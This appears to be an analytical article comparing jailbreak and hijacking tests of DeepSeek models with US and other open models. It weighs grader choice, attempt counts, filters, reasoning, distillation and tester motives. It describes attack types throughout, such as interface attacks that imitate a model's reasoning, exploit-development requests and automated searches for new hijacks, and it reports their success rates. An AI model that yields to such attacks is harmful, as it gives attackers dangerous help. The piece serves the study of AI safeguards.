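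One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the first grader and 2.7% according to the third. When the researchers read 50 of the responses behind the 96.0% figure, they found that in 31 the model had only restated the request. Cisco had people check its jailbreaks, so an error that large is unlikely in its test.

The number of attempts had a similar effect. One attack was 32 points more successful than another when it had up to 25 attempts per request and the other had one. The first attack was 50 points less successful when both had five, though the researchers had also changed how it searched. In a separate experiment, they asked Llama 2 each harmful question 100 times without a jailbreak. The language-model grader had found no harmful answers when each question was asked once, but with 100 tries it found at least one for half the questions.

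Cisco doesn't say in its post how many attempts it allowed, so we can't tell from its 100% figure how likely a single attempt was to succeed. It set the temperature to 0, which makes the test easier to reproduce, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that deterministic settings like this hide harmful answers a model would occasionally give at normal settings. This can improve scores most for models that usually refuse, so Cisco's setting might have helped o1-preview's score more than R1's.

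These findings are mostly about ranking attacks, and for this dispute the ranking of models matters more. Averaging the paper's figures over all eight attacks gives each model's rate under each grader:

| Grader | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Specific and convincing answer | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three graders ranked the models in the same order, but the gap between first and last ranged from 13 to 42 points depending on the grader. This suggests that a tester's methods can greatly change the size of a gap without changing which model does worse, though results from three small models can't establish a general rule.

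Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, make a related objection to tests that use one version of an attack. They want testers to report results across many settings, because attackers can adjust most jailbreaks and success rates vary with the settings. NIST's headline figure of 94% came from one common jailbreaking technique. A US developer that had already blocked that technique would look very safe, even if other techniques still worked.

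CAISI avoided much of this problem in 2026 by using the most effective public jailbreak for each model. It also checked how much relevant detail the responses contained. For GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to reduce that detail, so counting compliance alone would have exaggerated what an attacker gained.

DeepSeek's 85.9% for R1 is hard to attribute to one unusually effective attack, since the company drew on more than 2,000 templates. The figure is also lower than Cisco's 100%, as expected from a test that didn't search for a jailbreak suited to each request.

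### Hartford's critique

Hartford made the fullest public case that politics had distorted the 2025 evaluation. He argued that CAISI had presented an ordinary weakness as a national threat. His main complaints were that CAISI:

- compared DeepSeek's models with no other open models, such as Llama or Mistral;
- tested no early US models, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak;
- used private benchmarks that nobody outside could reproduce;
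- looked for Chinese political bias but not for American bias;
- blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights at home, which doesn't.

The first complaint is wrong, because one of the four US models in the evaluation was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has released. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" in the same essay but doesn't mention that CAISI had tested it. He would have been right to say that one open US model is too few. In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1, so adding a Llama model could have changed the impression the evaluation left.

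If GPT-3 had been equally weak on these tests, that would have supported Hartford's view that DeepSeek had spent less on safety so far. But a comparison with early US models wouldn't have helped a company choosing a model in September 2025.

His point about private benchmarks is partly fair. According to NIST, CAISI used both public benchmarks and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training their models on them, but DeepSeek and everyone else then have to take the results on trust. Cisco used HarmBench, which is public, so others can test R1 on the same collection of requests.

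Hartford is right that the app and the weights carry different privacy risks, but this is irrelevant to jailbreaking. He also stresses that NIST found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models, but NIST didn't claim in its announcement that there were any. In an August 2025 letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), senators had already asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to look for backdoors and other vulnerabilities in Chinese open models such as R1. They also asked how he would use CAISI to investigate possible harm to Americans.

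Hartford had good reason to suspect the motive behind the tests. In the NIST announcement, Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. It is reasonable to expect an agency under him to choose its comparisons and write its headlines with US industry's interests in mind.

But a political motive doesn't show that the measurements were wrong. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 is some evidence against a simple bias against Chinese models. Under the same policy, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, also a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and appeared harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other Chinese models it tested.

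### Testers' interests

Commercial motives raise a similar problem. Cisco sells the kind of guardrails it recommended, Enkrypt AI and Promptfoo sell security testing, and Anthropic competes directly with DeepSeek. A vendor gets more attention by reporting a 100% failure rate while a model is in the headlines than by publishing a careful comparison a few months later. It also has little reason to stress that Llama 3.1 failed on 48 of the same 50 requests, a point readers made in the comments under Cisco's post.

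A vendor's interests are more likely to affect which results it publishes and how it describes them than whether a given response was harmful. They are a good reason to discount multiples published without the underlying rates, such as Enkrypt's, and to prefer tests with published requests, settings and grading. They give less reason to doubt Cisco's count for R1, because Cisco reported equally unflattering counts for two US models.

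FAR.AI has no competing model to sell, and its first study found a much smaller difference than Cisco's. This fits the suspicion that vendors favoured dramatic results, although the two groups also scored their attacks differently. A year later, FAR.AI also reported that its attacks on V4-Pro almost always succeeded, in a test that included no US model to make DeepSeek look worse by comparison.

DeepSeek's own tests also found a gap, though the company had the opposite interest from Cisco and CAISI. DeepSeek chose the questions, the templates, the grader and the rival models, and it found R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks to be 55 points higher than GPT-4o's and 74 points higher than o1's. These figures rule out the idea that hostile testers invented the difference, but they don't show how much of it came from training, because the rival models may have had filters.

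## Comparisons that can tell the explanations apart

If a tester runs every model in the same way, differences in filters can't explain differences in scores. Comparing models that share a country, a base model or a policy of releasing weights controls for those factors too. No single comparison controls for everything, but some control for several factors at once, and the five explanations then predict different results.

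| Comparison | What is the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | Country, open weights, tester, attacks, no added filters | Developer, training data, release date |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models | Open weights, reasoning before answering | Country, developer, size, release date |
| A reasoning model and a chat model built on one base | Developer, country, base model | All the training after the base model |
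| One hybrid model with thinking on and off | The weights | Whether the model reasons before it answers |
| DeepSeek's successive releases | Developer, country, open weights | Nearly everything about the training |

Comparing V3 with R1 is an example of the third kind, and different studies got different results. The distillation explanation is the hardest to test with any of these comparisons, because outsiders don't know what DeepSeek's large models learned from.

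### Three Chinese models in one test

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights on its own servers. All three developers are subject to the same Chinese rules. If those rules were the main cause of DeepSeek's weaknesses, the other two models should share them, whereas the three could differ widely if the cause was DeepSeek's own priorities.

They did differ on hijacking. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. Z.ai might have trained the model against those attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US ones. The automated test covered only one attacker task and one kind of planted material, with five runs, and CAISI says in its summary only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially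 more robust" than the other Chinese models.

Greater general ability is unlikely to be the reason. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, the test of PhD-level science, and V4-Pro scored 90.4%. On a benchmark of real software problems, they scored 75.3% and 73.6%. V4-Pro was slightly ahead on a private programming benchmark, and GLM-5.2 had a clearer lead only on cyber tasks.

Regulation therefore can't explain why V4 was easier to hijack than GLM-5.2. The result fits the view that developers' choices matter, but it doesn't show which ones. Z.ai published no safeguard or hijacking results of its own for GLM-5.2, so there is little direct evidence that it worked harder on safety than DeepSeek did.

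Distillation is another possible explanation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not Z.ai, of collecting Claude's outputs, and the two models that did worse came from the accused companies. With only three developers, that match would occur by chance one time in three.

The biology results look more like a weakness that GLM-5.2 and V4 share. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, both with and without a jailbreak, and V4 answered even more often. The narrower version of the regulatory view predicts this, because Chinese rules don't name biological weapons. But the US models had their filters on, which may account for part of the gap.

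### Exploit development and the US models' filters

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 cyber requests, all of which stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working exploit. The framing of these tasks was not openly malicious. Because there were only ten, GLM-5.2's true refusal rate on such tasks could be as high as 28% by the Wilson interval.

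The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar gap in Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations against a simulated company network. Two Chinese developers thus left the same gap, and hacking is another danger missing from China's list of 31 risks.

CAISI's capability tests suggest that US developers' training leaves much the same gap. CAISI ran three US models in these tests without filters but with their trained refusals intact. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The US models could hardly have scored that well if they had refused most of the tasks. Any protection the public versions offer against this kind of request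 therefore probably comes mainly from filters, as the test-design view predicts.

In the same assessment, filters can't explain the hijacking gap between V4 and GLM-5.2, because neither model had filters, but they could explain much of the difference between Chinese and US models on exploit development.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model came close to being an ideal test of safety effort. The company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. Because the two models also share a developer and a country, any difference in their safeguards should come from later training.

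Z.ai also said it had given safety more attention this time. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, and would offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. They quoted an observer who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. DeepSeek could have taken the same precautions under the same rules.

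In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

That looks like a sharp decline from GLM-5.2, which mostly refused malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests two months earlier, even under the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But the researchers used different techniques and requests from CAISI's, and they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Only testing both models with the same attacks could explain the difference. The safeguards may have weakened, or CAISI's jailbreaks may have been too mild to expose a weakness that GLM-5.2 already had.

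### gpt-oss as the American open model

OpenAI's gpt-oss is American, but like DeepSeek's models it is open-weight and reasons before it answers. If the gap came from comparing unfiltered models with filtered services, gpt-oss without filters should score about as badly as DeepSeek's models. It should also score badly if training for reasoning always ruins a model's refusals. Under the other three explanations, it could be much safer.

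CAISI included gpt-oss in its September 2025 evaluation, but NIST announced only a combined jailbreak rate for the US reference models, 8%, against 94% for R1-0528. If the 8% is a plain average of all four US models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and that only if the other three complied with none. Ticong gives a range of 5% to 12% for the US models. If that range covers each model separately, gpt-oss complied with at most 12%.

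On that reading, R1-0528 was at least 62 points worse than an open American model. Filters are unlikely to explain the gap, because CAISI could run both gpt-oss and R1-0528 from their weights. The hijacking result is less helpful because NIST compared DeepSeek's agents with those running on US "frontier" models, a group that may not include gpt-oss.

### A ranking of 32 open models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reports separate scores for gpt-oss. It covers 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers, who work at Huawei, ran every model on their own machines without filters. They used five public sets of harmful requests, two of which include a total of 56 jailbreaks.

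They also added two kinds of attack that imitate a model's own reasoning, each in a weaker and a stronger form. The first kind, called message attacks here, stays within the user's message. The second, interface attacks, uses a programming feature available to anyone who runs the weights and through some hosted services.

The ranking reflects each model's worst results:

model's score = average, over the five request sets, of its highest attack success rate on that set

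One bad setting therefore outweighs several good ones. The researchers tested models that can run with or without thinking in both modes, giving them about twice as many chances to fail. Two of these were gpt-oss models, which still ranked first and third for safety among the 32 models. The smaller one, with 20 billion parameters, came first, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next thinking model came second. The three weakest families were DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, an older Mistral model and ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

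gpt-oss was unusually robust compared with other open models, although some attacks did work on it and Hartford had dismissed it as easy to jailbreak. The 32 ranked models included models distilled from R1, but not R1 itself. DeepSeek released those distilled models about seven months before gpt-oss came out.

The ranking counts against the simplest version of the regulatory view. Eight of the 13 families came from Chinese developers, three from American ones and two from Mistral, which is French. The first and third families in the ranking were American and the second was Chinese, while the bottom three included a French one. Alibaba's models also got safer between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-Next, and nothing in China's rules prevented DeepSeek from making similar progress.

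Li and colleagues suggest that these differences reflect how much each company invested in safety and how mature its training methods were. But they infer this from the scores themselves, and the same circular reasoning weakens Hartford's argument about spending.

Bias towards the researchers' employer, Huawei, doesn't seem to have shaped the ranking, since its openPangu model did worse than a small Llama model more than a year older. The grader, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, is a possible source of error because it might favour the style of Alibaba's own refusals. It also sometimes marked a model's thinking as unsafe when the model was only explaining why it would refuse. In one example, it labelled a refusal by gpt-oss "unsafe" about 10% of the time. Li and colleagues took the majority of nine gradings, which at that error rate would be wrong less than once in a thousand times if the errors are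 independent.

### The distilled models in the same study

The study also bears on the claim that distillation removes refusals. Li and colleagues compared five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs with what they took to be the same models before that training. They concluded that simple distillation of reasoning causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment".

Their most dramatic example is the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose rate under message attacks on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, was 7.9% before distillation and 58.6% after. But the 7.9% is for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek started from Llama 3.3, so some of the 51-point difference could come from changes Meta made between those versions. Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3.3 for their comparison and found a much smaller drop in safety.

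The other pairs are less consistent. Distillation made little difference to two Qwen models under message attacks, and it made a third, with 32 billion parameters, more resistant. Two of these three started from base models without refusal training, so they had little resistance for distillation to weaken.

The newest pair goes against the claim. DeepSeek made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by training on outputs from R1-0528, and it can be compared with Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B. With thinking on, these were the rates of unsafe responses on SorryBench, a large set of harmful requests:

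| Stronger form of attack | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek's distilled version |
|---|---|---|
| Message attack | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Interface attack | 36.5% | 37.3% |

DeepSeek's examples produced a model that was safer than Alibaba's under one attack and about equally safe under the other. The distillation view predicts a loss of safety under both. The outcome more likely depends on what the examples contain and whether the student model already refused harmful requests. "Systematic" also seems too strong for five pairs with such different results.

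### Chat and reasoning models built on one base

Some developers release a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1. Comparing the two models tests the effects of reasoning training while keeping the company and country the same. If that training weakens refusals, the reasoning model should score worse on safety tests than the chat model.

Li and colleagues tested three of these pairs, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 line and one from Mistral. Mistral's reasoning model was consistently less safe than its chat model. The Qwen reasoning models were also more vulnerable than their chat counterparts when the researchers added no attack of their own, but they resisted the strongest interface attacks better. Because the ranking uses each model's worst result, this resistance put the Qwen3-Next reasoning model second overall, well ahead of its chat counterpart.

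These results give the reasoning view some support. They suggest that reasoning makes a model less safe against ordinary requests and jailbreaks, but safer when an attack has already pushed it towards complying, because it may reconsider as it goes on reasoning. Both effects are much smaller than the gap of more than 80 points that CAISI measured between R1-0528 and the US models. Comparing these pairs also has the same flaw as comparing V3 with R1, because the developers may have given the two models in each pair different amounts of safety training.

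### The same weights with thinking on and off

Hybrid models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, allow the tightest comparison because the weights stay the same. If a long chain of thought gives attackers more to exploit, turning it off should make the model safer. This comparison isolates the effect of thinking at the time of answering, but it can't measure the effect of reasoning training, which shaped the weights used in both modes.

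Li and colleagues tested ten hybrids. The table gives unsafe rates for four of them on SorryBench, which includes 20 jailbreak methods, without the added message or interface attacks:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, final answer only | Thinking on, thoughts and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
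| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Thinking tripled the unsafe rate of Qwen3-32B but lowered that of GLM-4.5-Air, an earlier Z.ai model. On average it raised the rate by 7 points, or by only 1.5 points when counting just the final answers. Most of the average increase therefore came from harmful material in the thoughts. This matters more for DeepSeek, which shows the chain of thought, than for a company that hides it.

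Other families were just as divided. Thinking helped gpt-oss and Seed-OSS resist jailbreaks and made openPangu more vulnerable.

Most of the hybrid models were safer against interface attacks with thinking on. Under the strongest attack, the larger gpt-oss gave unsafe responses to none of the AdvBench prompts with thinking on and to 35.2% with it forced off. OpenAI didn't design gpt-oss to run without thinking, and in one published example the smaller model reasoned anyway, so this unusual setup may account for part of the difference.

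These results don't support a general rule that thinking makes a model easier to attack. None of the ten hybrids was DeepSeek's, so the results don't show how thinking affects V3.1 and its successors.

### One attack on seven hosted models

Li and colleagues also tried interface attacks on hosted models, including DeepSeek's V3.2. DeepSeek offered developers two features that accept this kind of input. The rates are for AdvBench:

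| Hosted model | No attack | Interface attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat feature | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion feature | 40.6% | 93.5% |

All seven models ran as services, with whatever protections their providers applied. Through the chat feature, V3.2 did far worse than the models from OpenAI and Anthropic but better than both of Google's. Google and OpenAI are in the same country and both train their models to reason, so neither country nor reasoning training can explain the gap of more than 75 points between the two companies' models.

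The two V3.2 rows show how much the results depend on configuration. Without any attack, the same model produced unsafe responses to 1.7% of requests through one feature and 40.6% through the other. The OpenAI results may also make the company's training look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues used features that DeepSeek and Anthropic had built for this kind of input, but they sent the other companies' models a similar message, which those services may have handled differently.

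### DeepSeek's versions over time

If DeepSeek's early models scored poorly on safety tests because the company gave safety little attention, its later models should have scored better as it gave safety more. Checking this requires using the same test on models from R1 to V4 or later.

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, the newest of the three DeepSeek models was not the most secure, so security had not improved steadily up to then. When CAISI tested V4's safeguards in July 2026, it used a newer set of hijacking scenarios and requests and left out R1.

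FAR.AI also tested R1 and V4-Pro, but fifteen months apart and with different attacks. *LITMUS* tested V3.2 and V4-Pro on the same scenarios, but its margins of error were too wide to show a trend. So R1-0528's 94% in CAISI's test and V4-Pro's near-100% in FAR.AI's are not evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards got worse.

CAISI already has a method for comparing the abilities of models that took different tests. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

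chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. This method can place two models on one scale even if they never attempted the same task, as long as other models attempted both sets of tasks. CAISI has used it to rank 35 models.

The same formula could describe safeguards, with θ as a model's resistance and δ as an attack's strength. A model whose θ is 2 units above an attack's δ would resist it about 88% of the time. The same model would resist an attack 3 units stronger only 27% of the time. A scale like this would separate DeepSeek's progress from the testers' progress in finding better attacks.

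The formula would probably fit safety data less well than exam scores, because it assumes that an attack strong against one model is strong against all. Li and colleagues found that different models are vulnerable to different attacks. One family of jailbreaks made the Qwen3-Next thinking model, one of the safest in the study, 4.4 times as likely to respond unsafely.

### Experiments that would settle more

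The simplest missing test would run the same requests and attacks on every DeepSeek release from R1 to V4.1-Flash, with thinking on and off wherever a model allows both. Anyone with enough hardware could still run it. Adding gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would cover most of the other comparisons too.

CAISI could measure the effect of filters by running its jailbreaks on V4 and on the unfiltered US models from its capability tests.

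Only DeepSeek could produce the decisive evidence on reasoning training. It could fine-tune V3-Base once on all 800,000 of R1's samples and once on only the 178,000 general ones, then give both versions the same safety tests. If the first version refused much less often, the reasoning examples would be the cause. DeepSeek could also repeat R1's last round of training with two or four times as many steps using the safety grader. A large fall in jailbreak rates with little loss of ability would be strong evidence that DeepSeek had stopped too early. The repaired versions of R1 suggest that plain refusals would improve more than resistance to jailbreaks.

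An academic group could test the distillation explanation by training two copies of a small chat model on the same mathematics questions, one with a closed US model's answers and the other with human-written answers. If refusals fell by the same amount in both copies, the cause would be training on examples that contain no refusals, whoever wrote them.

Regulation is harder to vary, but China's national standard took effect on 1 November 2025, between the releases of V3.2-Exp and V3.2. If the standard influenced DeepSeek's work, V3.2 should have improved on the 31 risks it lists and much less on weapons and hacking. DeepSeek helped draft the standard and may have prepared for it early, so finding no difference between the two models would be only weak evidence against that influence.
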